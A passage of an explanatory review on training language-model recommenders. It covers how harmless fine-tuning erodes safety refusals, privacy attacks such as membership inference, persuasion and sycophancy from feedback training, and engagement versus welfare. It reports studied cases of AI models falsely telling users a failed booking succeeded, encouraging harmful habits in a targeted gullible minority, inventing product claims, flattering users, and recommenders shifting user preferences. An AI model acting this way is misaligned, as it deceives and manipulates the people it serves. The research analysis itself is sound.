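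The team tested the finished models on seven benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, coding and instruction-following, and reports that the models retain general knowledge. The only test in the category it labels "Alignment" is IFEval, which measures whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. None of the seven benchmarks measures whether the model refuses harmful requests.

According to the *OneReason Technical Report*, a recommender built on Qwen3-8B also kept its general abilities on four benchmarks, at least when it reasoned in writing before answering. The researchers call this preliminary evidence. On three of their own tasks, however, including topic generation, an eight-billion-weight LC-Rec trained by SFT alone scored zero, while untuned Qwen3-8B scored 40.7, 25.5 and 8.6.

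The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a precaution at an earlier stage. The developers first train a compact model on general text alone to rebuild its language ability, then include some general text in the recommender training.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

Chatbot developers train models to refuse requests for help with things like violence or fraud. To test this, researchers send a model a set of harmful requests and use a second model to judge the answers. The compliance rate below is the share of answers judged unsafe, which most papers call the attack success rate.

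In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on as few as 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. When they trained all the weights on 100 examples, five passes in batches of 20 updated the weights only 25 times. They tested each model as released and after extra training on 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. The table shows compliance rates averaged over two runs.

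| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

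The extra safety training reduced compliance to zero but gave little lasting protection. Results with another instruction dataset, Dolly, were similar, at 64.5% to 79.6% after 100 examples.

The released Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the same 25 updates. Guo and colleagues describe this loss of general ability as mild by comparison, but it is large and suggests that the training settings were harsh. LoRA, which TALLRec used, left MMLU almost unchanged and preserved most refusals after training on 100 examples, but its protection weakened with 5,000.

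LoRA was much less protective in *Unforgotten Safety* by Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025). They safety-trained Llama-2-7B and then used LoRA to teach it one of three harmless tasks. Compliance reached 66.0% after 5,000 maths problems and 46.4% after 10,000 coding examples, but only 6.2% after 5,000 examples of labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative. The experiment doesn't show why the results differ so much. One possibility is that maths and coding answers are long, helpful explanations, while a review label is a single word.

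In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on questions about telecommunications network standards and equipment. On one set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1's compliance rose from 11.3% to 17.5% after fine-tuning on 80 examples, and to 27.0% with the largest dataset, which had 600,000.

They also tested two public telecom models that other researchers had built by continued pre-training, followed by instruction tuning without safety examples. These models complied with 73% to 89% of requests on the two general test sets. Djuhera and colleagues write that developers usually start from base models that have never learned to refuse. If that was the case here, the training did not cause a loss of refusals. The same distinction applies to recommenders. Shopify's Qwen3 models started from base versions, whereas OpenOneRec started from a version of Qwen3 that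 had already undergone instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, attribute the loss to gradual drift in the weights. They trained one copy of a model to be unsafe and treated the difference between its weights and the original's as a "danger" direction. During harmless fine-tuning, they measured how far the weights had moved that way:

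$$p(t) = \langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \hat V_{\text{danger}} \rangle,$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_t$ are the weights at the start and at step $t$, and $\hat V_{\text{danger}}$ is the direction scaled to length 1. With 5,000 Dolly examples, Qwen3-8B's weights moved about 6 units while its safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. The model seems to tolerate some movement before its refusals collapse. Deliberately shifting the weights in the same direction also made the model less safe, so there is more behind the explanation than two curves that move together.

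Other researchers blame conflicting gradients. They argue that a few harmless examples change the weights in ways that directly undo safety training, so removing those examples should preserve refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. With one measure of conflict, compliance was still 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With another, the model with the most safety training complied more often after training on low-conflict examples (71%) than on random ones (63%). Conflict may therefore worsen the damage but isn't necessary for it.

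A third explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Once a model has started with "I'm sorry", it is likely to go on to refuse. Djuhera and colleagues compared telecom-tuned models with an unaligned base model, token by token, and found that they differed strongly at the first few tokens and then quickly became similar. Guo and colleagues made a damaged Llama begin its answers with a refusal phrase, without changing its weights. Compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, so the model had evidently kept much of its ability to refuse.

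Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the last layers. After fine-tuning, refusals were 11.2 times as sensitive to small weight changes in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model converts that state almost directly into the first word of its answer, so copying the state nearly guarantees copying the word.

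### Remedies and their costs

If the ability to refuse survives inside the model, restoring refusals should take little training. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring compliance with harmful requests back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough for recovery after training on 5,000 harmless ones.

Alssum and colleagues tried to prevent the loss with methods from continual learning, the study of how to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Dark experience replay (DER) stores some harmful requests $x$ along with the safe model's raw output scores $z$. It then adds a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever the new model's scores $f_\theta(x)$ move away from the stored ones:

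$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2.$$

A-GEM also stores examples but uses them to correct each update. If the task gradient $g$ points against the safety gradient $s$, A-GEM removes the opposing part:

$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s.$$

With $s = (1, 0)$ and $g = (-0.5, 1)$, the corrected gradient is $(0, 1)$, which still trains the model on the task but no longer works directly against safety. Learning without forgetting (LwF) stores no examples and keeps the model's internal states close to the safe model's. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety.

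| Method | Maths: compliance | Maths: correct | Code: compliance | Code: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

DER and A-GEM preserved refusals with little loss of accuracy, using safety examples that amounted to only 5% of the task data. A-GEM's success suggests that gradient conflict deserves more weight than Guo and colleagues give it. They selected low-conflict examples before training, whereas A-GEM checks for conflict at every training step.

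The main drawback of DER is that the model refuses too much. In a version of the experiment with some harmful training data, DER models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and at most 3% with LwF. A film recommender that refused to discuss *Fargo* because the plot involves a kidnapping would be of little use, even if it scored as safe on the benchmark.

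When Djuhera and colleagues added ten refusals to the 80-example telecom dataset, Llama-3.1's compliance fell from 17.5% to 9.8%, while its accuracy on telecom questions fell by less than a point.

### Do recommenders lose their refusals?

None of these experiments involved training a model on users' histories, so they don't show that recommender training weakens refusals. The telecom results make this plausible, because technical telecom questions are as unrelated to harmful requests as lists of films are. Recommender training also tends to be much more extensive, especially in systems such as PLUM that include continued pre-training.

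The format of the training data could increase or limit the damage to refusals. Djuhera and colleagues cite earlier findings that lists and tables make the damage worse, and a viewing history is a list. But TALLRec outputs only "Yes" or "No", much like the film-review task that did little harm. A model that always trains on one fixed recommendation prompt might also change its behaviour mainly for that prompt and still refuse harmful requests in ordinary conversation. A developer could check for damage by testing the model on a standard set of harmful requests before and after training, using the prompt format that customers will use.

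Refusals don't matter for every system. Shopify uses constrained decoding, so its model can output only product codes and can't answer a harmful request in text. It could still recommend a harmful product, but that is a separate problem. Refusals matter when the model also writes to users, as conversational recommenders do. They also matter when developers publish the weights, as the OpenOneRec team did, because anyone can then run the model without the service's restrictions.

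### What a model can reveal about its users

Restricting a model to item codes doesn't remove the privacy risk, because its recommendations can still reveal information about the training data. If Ines's history is unusual, the model may learn her particular sequence during SFT instead of a pattern that many viewers share.

In a membership-inference attack, someone who already knows a person's history tries to work out whether it was in the training data. A common approach compares the tuned model with a reference model that did not train on that person:

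$$\text{score} = \log P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x).$$

Suppose the tuned model gives *Twelve Monkeys* a probability of 0.30 after Ines's five films and the reference model gives it 0.10. The score is 1.1, which suggests that her record was in the data. For someone whose record wasn't in the data, the probabilities might be 0.12 and 0.10, with a score of 0.2. The reference model is necessary because a popular film can be probable for anyone. The attack is harder if the service shows only a ranked list without probabilities. Membership would reveal a lot about someone if the service recommended treatments for an illness, though it may seem trivial for a film service.

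Memorisation can reveal more, because an attacker who knows part of a user's history might get the model to supply the rest. The YouTube model that proposed new interests often repeated its training examples, but those were pairings of topics, not anyone's personal history.

Repetition generally makes memorisation more likely, and the amount of repetition varies widely within a single system. In Shopify's main training run, the model saw less than an eighth of the recorded interaction sequences, but it saw one set of 1.1 million examples, each containing a written buyer profile, about 76 times. The model was learning to predict products from each profile, not to recite the profile itself, because the loss excluded the profile text.

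Wang and colleagues' survey of trustworthy recommendation describes several ways to measure these risks, including how well an attack separates members from non-members and how often crafted queries extract a user's data. The researchers consider measures of memorisation and extraction underexplored for LLM-based recommenders. They add that most privacy tests measure leaks from training data and miss leaks during use, such as those from stored conversations or prompts sent to an outside company's model.

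Differential privacy, a standard defence, adds noise during training to limit any one record's influence. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. An attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the data can then be at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ sure that it was, which is 62% for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. But if the guarantee covers single training examples and a user contributed five, the effective $\varepsilon$ for that user is 2.5 and the limit rises to 92%. The noise also hides patterns that only a few people share, so users with unusual tastes probably lose the most accuracy.

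Researchers usually measure the accuracy lost to such defences as a drop in recall or NDCG. Wang and colleagues note that the field has no shared privacy benchmark or standard set of attacks, which makes it hard to compare leakage, or the accuracy lost in preventing it, across studies.

A person may also ask a service to delete their data after training. Retraining a large model from scratch for each request would cost too much, so researchers are developing "unlearning" methods that try to remove one record's influence from the trained model. They mostly test these methods by checking the model's outputs, but Wang and colleagues point out that this can't guarantee the influence is gone from the weights. The refusal experiments give a reason to take this concern seriously, because ten examples restored a behaviour that had almost disappeared from the outputs.

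## Persuasion and flattery when a model is trained on user reactions

A recommender that outputs only item codes can get more clicks only by choosing different items, but a model that also writes to the user can get them by describing the items differently. Suppose Ines would click on *Gattaca* 30% of the time after an accurate description, and on *Fargo* 20% of the time. If calling *Fargo* "a mind-bending thriller in the spirit of *Twelve Monkeys*" raises its rate to 35%, training on clicks will favour *Fargo* with the false description. The log would contain a click in either case, so the training signal can't distinguish a better choice of film from a more persuasive description.

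### Which reactions enter the reward

Advertising is the simplest case because the product is fixed and only the wording varies. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language model called AdLlama. The researchers took past advertisements that had the same image but different text, and trained a reward model to give higher scores to text that drew more clicks. They then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives, to make high-scoring text more probable. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) writes a similar aim as a formula. With $\text{ctr}$ for the click rate, $y$ for the generated text and $y_{\text{hu}}$ for the text a person wrote for the same product, training maximises the average of

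$$\text{ctr}(y) - \text{ctr}(y_{\text{hu}}).$$

The formula has no term for whether the text is true, so any check on accuracy has to come from another part of the system.

A conversational recommender chooses the item as well as the words. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback*, trained one on film conversations with a reward built from three signals:

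- how long the user spends on the response
- how much the emotional tone improves after the recommendation
- how similar the item is to the user's request

Only the third signal depends purely on the item. A warm, enthusiastic reply could raise the other two even if the film is a poor match.

The hit ratio in the top five rose from 42.3% after SFT to 56.0% after reinforcement learning, or to 46.9% with the tone signal alone. Yang and colleagues also report a 17.1% gain in "satisfaction", but they calculated it from engagement and tone, which were already in the reward, and did not ask users how satisfied they were. The gain therefore shows that training raised the reward it was optimizing. The model was a small version of GPT-2, and the researchers simulated both the users and the time spent on each response. They observed that the model's language became more positive, which a reward for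 improved tone would encourage.

### Sales pitches for simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to persuade also makes it less truthful. They gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B descriptions of 1,024 electronic products from Amazon and asked for sales pitches that stayed true to the descriptions. Each model wrote two pitches per product. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different customers, each of whom commented on both pitches and chose one. They then fine-tuned each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with campaign speeches and with social media posts about news articles.

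Each trained model then competed with its untrained version on new products, candidates and articles. In the table, a gain of 5.9 means the trained model won 55.9% of these contests. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content, and the table gives the share it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Task and flagged behaviour | Qwen: gain | Qwen: flagged | Llama: gain | Llama: flagged |
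|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% to 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, invented figures | 3.0 | 5.7% to 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Elections, populist language | 3.0 | 26.7% to 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, invented figures | 7.5 | 1.7% to 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% to 5.5% |
| Social media, unsafe encouragement | 7.5 | 1.6% to 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% to 1.4% |

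In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed the reported death toll from 78 to 80.

Most of the increases are small. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14% in relative terms, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, and the rate it found for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so the increase could be noise in the judging. The rise in Qwen's social media posts with invented figures, from about 17 to 49, is harder to dismiss. But Llama invented fewer figures in its posts after training.

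The sales figures don't support El and Zou's description of the results as a bargain that trades alignment for competitive success very well. Even if every additional misrepresentation had turned a lost contest into a win, Llama's win rate would have risen by only 0.3 points, but it rose by 5.9. Most of the improvement must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag. Some of those may still have contained exaggerations, such as "high-quality materials", but others may just have been better written. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and the first is a gain in win rate, not in actual sales.

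The simulated customers in these tests had short biographies, some describing film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiments with customers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Win rates rose again, and so did misrepresentation and populist language, by 18% and 19% on average. But invented figures in campaign speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. A related paper, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), reports strategic deception among language-model agents that researchers evaluated and fine-tuned in simulated negotiations.

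El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pairs of pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. Training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to real people as well as to simulated customers. The test didn't look at the inaccurate pitches separately, so it doesn't show that people fall for the false claims.

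### When only a few users reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports much more serious effects, in conversations the researchers designed to make such effects possible. Llama-3-8B talked with simulated users, and another language model supplied the users' ratings. After each round, the researchers trained Llama on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then collected new ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it learns from individual examples marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

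In one setting, a user asks for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users describe a harmful habit such as drinking and approve of replies that support it, and the model learned to encourage the habit.

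Most real people probably wouldn't reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the 2% from background text in the prompt, which often described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also appeared when the text didn't describe them as gullible.

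This behaviour is hard to notice because it barely changes average approval. Suppose encouragement raises the approval rate by 50 percentage points among the 2% of users who like it and lowers it among the rest. Encouraging everyone would reduce overall approval, but encouraging only the 2% would raise it by one point, which an A/B test would show as a small improvement. On standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the trained model also scored the same as the original when 2% of users were affected. A recommender could get the same kind of clue from each user's viewing or shopping history.

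The two remedies tested had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

These experiments show what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but they don't measure how many real users would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their settings is unrealistic.

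### Training on real users' reactions

Simulated audiences may be more gullible than people. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the harm. Meta and OpenAI have trained chatbots on real users' reactions, and the results provide evidence on whether it does.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Meta AI, a chatbot whose users can mark a message with a heart. Users do this for about one message in 1,000, often in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict hearts, then combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). They compared three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

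| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. For the lower weight, the 95% confidence interval was about 1% to 19%. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

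People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model with the higher weight began saying goodbye when users didn't want to leave, sometimes in every reply. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In this case, rewarding approval discouraged longer conversations, so flattery and engagement don't always go together.

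Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. People whose share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. But someone who already likes the chatbot will both give hearts and come back, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

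OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is a warning about A/B tests. In April 2025 it released an update to the model, then a main one in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

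OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the update. Automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user signals. The company's account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. But it does show that real users can approve of a model that its developer then judges harmful to them.

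Two user studies from 2026 found similar preferences. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people discussed their opinions with different versions of an assistant. They rated an objective version 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than the ordinary one on five-point scales of respect, satisfaction and trust. They rated versions designed to be more sycophantic about the same as the ordinary one, perhaps because it was already quite sycophantic.

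In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Training a model on these choices would therefore reward it for making people feel understood.

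### Changing what users want

Flattery and exaggeration win people's approval even if their tastes stay the same. When the reward counts reactions over a long period, a recommender can also gain by changing those tastes.

Suppose Ines opens a service 20 times and gets one recommendation each time. If the service keeps to her current taste, she clicks 30% of the time, for an expected 6 clicks. Alternatively, it could spend five sessions on celebrity gossip, which she clicks only 10% of the time. If those sessions give her a taste for gossip and she then clicks 60% of the time, the total is

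$$5 \times 0.10 + 15 \times 0.60 = 9.5.$$

Next-item training would not teach a model to change Ines's taste for the sake of later clicks. In the first session, science fiction has a 30% chance of a click and gossip 10%, so a model that predicts the next choice recommends science fiction. DPO and GRPO, as recommender researchers usually apply them, also score one recommendation or list at a time. A model trained in any of these ways might still change her taste by accident, but its training does not reward it for the clicks that follow.

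Reinforcement learning over many sessions does give that credit. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of recommending $a$ to a user in state $s$ as the immediate reward plus the value of the best recommendation afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the user's state after the recommendation, including any change in taste, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the next click matters. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) applied Q-learning to a simple simulated media service. The algorithm learned to shift the simulated users' preferences through its recommendations and to exploit the change. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can learn this strategy when tastes are easy to change, but it isn't evidence about how easily real tastes change.

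Companies could introduce the same incentive without intending to. If a model were rewarded when users returned the next month, it would also be rewarded for changing their tastes and habits in ways that brought them back. Kuaishou reports seven-day retention for OneRec-V2 but doesn't train the model on it directly.

Repeated retraining could have a similar effect even if every model only predicts the next item. Suppose Ines uses the service once a day, and one new version happens to show people more gossip. In a seven-day A/B test, that version gets 1.7 clicks from her and the old one gets 2.1, so the company rejects it. In a 20-day test, the new version gets 9.5 clicks and the old one gets 6. If the company launches it, the next model trains on a log in which people like Ines prefer gossip. The company has then selected for a change in users that no model planned. Longer tests, usually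 a safeguard against clickbait, favour the version that changes the user in this case.

A service can also raise its average click rate by changing who its users are. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of a media outlet that publishes inflammatory stories and drives moderate readers away. The remaining readers click more than those who left, so the system appears to have improved although nobody's taste has changed.

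The same difficulty affects one of OpenAI's responses to the GPT-4o episode. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of. But if OpenAI inferred satisfaction from continued use, the signal would also reward dependence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests that rewarding long conversations might encourage romantic messages and false claims of sentience. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations among unusually heavy users, and people who are already absorbed may prompt such messages.

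There is still no direct evidence that longer planning makes language models more manipulative. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so better algorithms could give a different result.

One proposed safeguard is to predict how a recommender will change users' tastes before it is deployed, and penalise that change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trains a model to predict how preferences respond to recommendations. It compares the predicted preferences with users' initial ones and with those they would have developed under random recommendations. In simulation, recommenders penalised for departing from these baselines kept preferences much closer to the resulting "safe shifts". The baseline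 is difficult to choose because a user might be grateful that recommendations gradually taught her to love opera, but a penalty for departing from her initial tastes would discourage that change.

### Rewarding honesty, and persuasion that helps

The reward can also favour truthfulness. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied conversations in which a business aim conflicts with honesty. Supervised fine-tuning for honesty made the model lie less often. Fifty steps of GRPO changed the rate by about two percentage points, whether the reward favoured the business or honesty, and neither change was statistically clear. Brief training on a commercial reward therefore doesn't always produce more deception.

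Telling a model to be honest seems less reliable. El and Zou's models had instructions to stay faithful to their sources. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language models acted as competing merchants under six honesty instructions. When the prompt pressed them to win sales, they invented product attributes in 43% to 93% of cases. Only a warning of a penalty to the merchant's reputation helped substantially, and it worked on just two of the models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The researchers prompted these models without training them, so the result shows the limits of instructions more than the limits of rewards.

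To reward honesty, a developer needs something to check claims against. Software can check a claim like "silicone" against a product description, but it can't check "you'll love this film" this way. As a partial solution for their chatbot, Han and colleagues suggest optimizing for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. That should discourage needless goodbyes, but it would discourage subtler flattery only if the helpfulness model gave it a low score. Outside rules are also uneven. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election data as unsafe but let them train models for sales and social media engagement.

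Persuasion can also serve the user. Ines may have avoided *Gattaca* because she expects a dull film about genetics. If she reads in the model's accurate description that it shares the bleak future and doomed hero she liked in *Twelve Monkeys*, she may watch it and be glad she did. This description raises the click rate just as the false description of *Fargo* did, so a developer would need to measure an outcome after the click. One test would recommend the same film to two random groups, one with a plain description and the other with the model's, and later ask those who watched it whether they were glad they had. A useful description should increase the share of people who watched the film and were glad, out of everyone who saw the recommendation, while one that only misleads people will increase clicks but not that share.

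## Whether engagement tracks user welfare

A developer who trains a recommender on clicks and watch time can argue that this helps users because people know their own tastes, so their logged choices show what they want. Economists call this inference "revealed preference". If it holds, higher engagement means that users are getting more of what they want. A model that predicts a user's choices better will, for example, put the right film at the top of the page and save her ten minutes of scrolling.

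The argument assumes that people choose what they want, that the log records free choices, and that better prediction saves effort. The second assumption is the easiest to fault. Ines chose from whatever an earlier recommender displayed, and if autoplay was on, some videos in her history started without her choosing them. Even the accounts a person follows depend partly on the algorithm. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that people are more likely to follow accounts that already appear in their feeds.

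Some indirect evidence suggests that prediction saves users effort. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews public data and the experience of staff from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, average time spent over three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users on a long-running chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Some of these people may have left sooner because finding something interesting took too long, but they would also have left sooner if the usual feed had been keeping them there after they wanted to stop.

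Saving users effort can also reduce engagement. If Ines wants to fix a dripping tap and the first video explains it well, she watches one video instead of five.

### Two selves in one session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a model to examine the remaining assumption, that people choose what they want. It compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest may empty the bowl and still hope the host won't refill it.

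Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having a reflective self that decides whether to open the app and knows when it has had enough, and an impulsive self that reacts to the last item and may continue anyway. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. They assume that the platform wants to make users happy but can observe only their behaviour, so the problem they describe would arise even without a profit motive.

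The model has four quantities:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- $W$ is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. The paper calls this "moreishness".

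A session starts with the items the user wants, on average $1/(1-q)$ of them, and each leaves her better off by $\bar v - W$. After that she gains nothing from further items, but she watches another $p/(1-p)$ on average before she gets free, and each costs her $W$. The expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

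If the second expression is negative, a user who knows this doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The table gives four possible feeds for Ines, with $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Cliffhangers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
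| Film essays | 0.875 | 0.50 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Celebrity gossip | 0.80 | 0.90 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

Switching the user from short reviews to cliffhangers makes her sessions 71% longer but cuts her benefit by almost 80%. In an A/B test that measured session length, cliffhangers would beat short reviews and tie with film essays, although she benefits seven times as much from the essays as from the cliffhangers.

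Ines would spend the most time on the app if it showed her gossip, but she would end up worse off than if she had never opened it. Under the model's assumptions, she foresees this and stays away. If she instead expects gossip to be as easy to stop reading as the short reviews, she will keep coming back.

Engagement and benefit can also diverge when no impulse is involved. Suppose one clear video about the tap is worth 6 to Ines, for a net benefit of 5. A drawn-out series of five videos, each worth 1.5, gives her a net benefit of only 2.5. She still chooses to watch every part, and the service records five times the engagement.

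Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement is a good guide when nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has similar value. If $p$ never exceeds $\alpha$, and $\bar v$ always stays within $\beta$ of some value $v_0$, then choosing the feed with the longest sessions costs the user at most

$$2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[T_S] + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $T_S$ is the session length under the feed that is best for her. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.05$, $v_0 = 2$ and a best session of five items, the most she can lose is 0.73, out of a benefit of about 5. They liken such a feed to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

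The model doesn't show whether people use any real service mainly because they value it or mainly on impulse, but it suggests how a company could find out. If people report less satisfaction after their longest sessions than after fairly long ones, the impulse to continue is probably outlasting their interest.

### What it takes to steer a feed

If Ines's feed doesn't match her preferences, she could try to correct it by refusing items she would rather not see. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses when this would benefit her overall. In his model, her reflective self decides whether to start an item, her impulsive self determines how long she stays, and the algorithm maximises engagement.

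Suppose a documentary holds Ines for 5 minutes and gossip for 20, though she values the documentary more. The algorithm earns more minutes from gossip unless she accepts it less than 5/20, or a quarter, of the time. Each refusal costs her the smaller enjoyment she would have had from the gossip, and she benefits only later, when the recommendations improve. If the habits of other users make gossip the algorithm's default, she will refuse only if she plans far enough ahead. Measured in recommendations, her horizon must exceed

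$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a},$$

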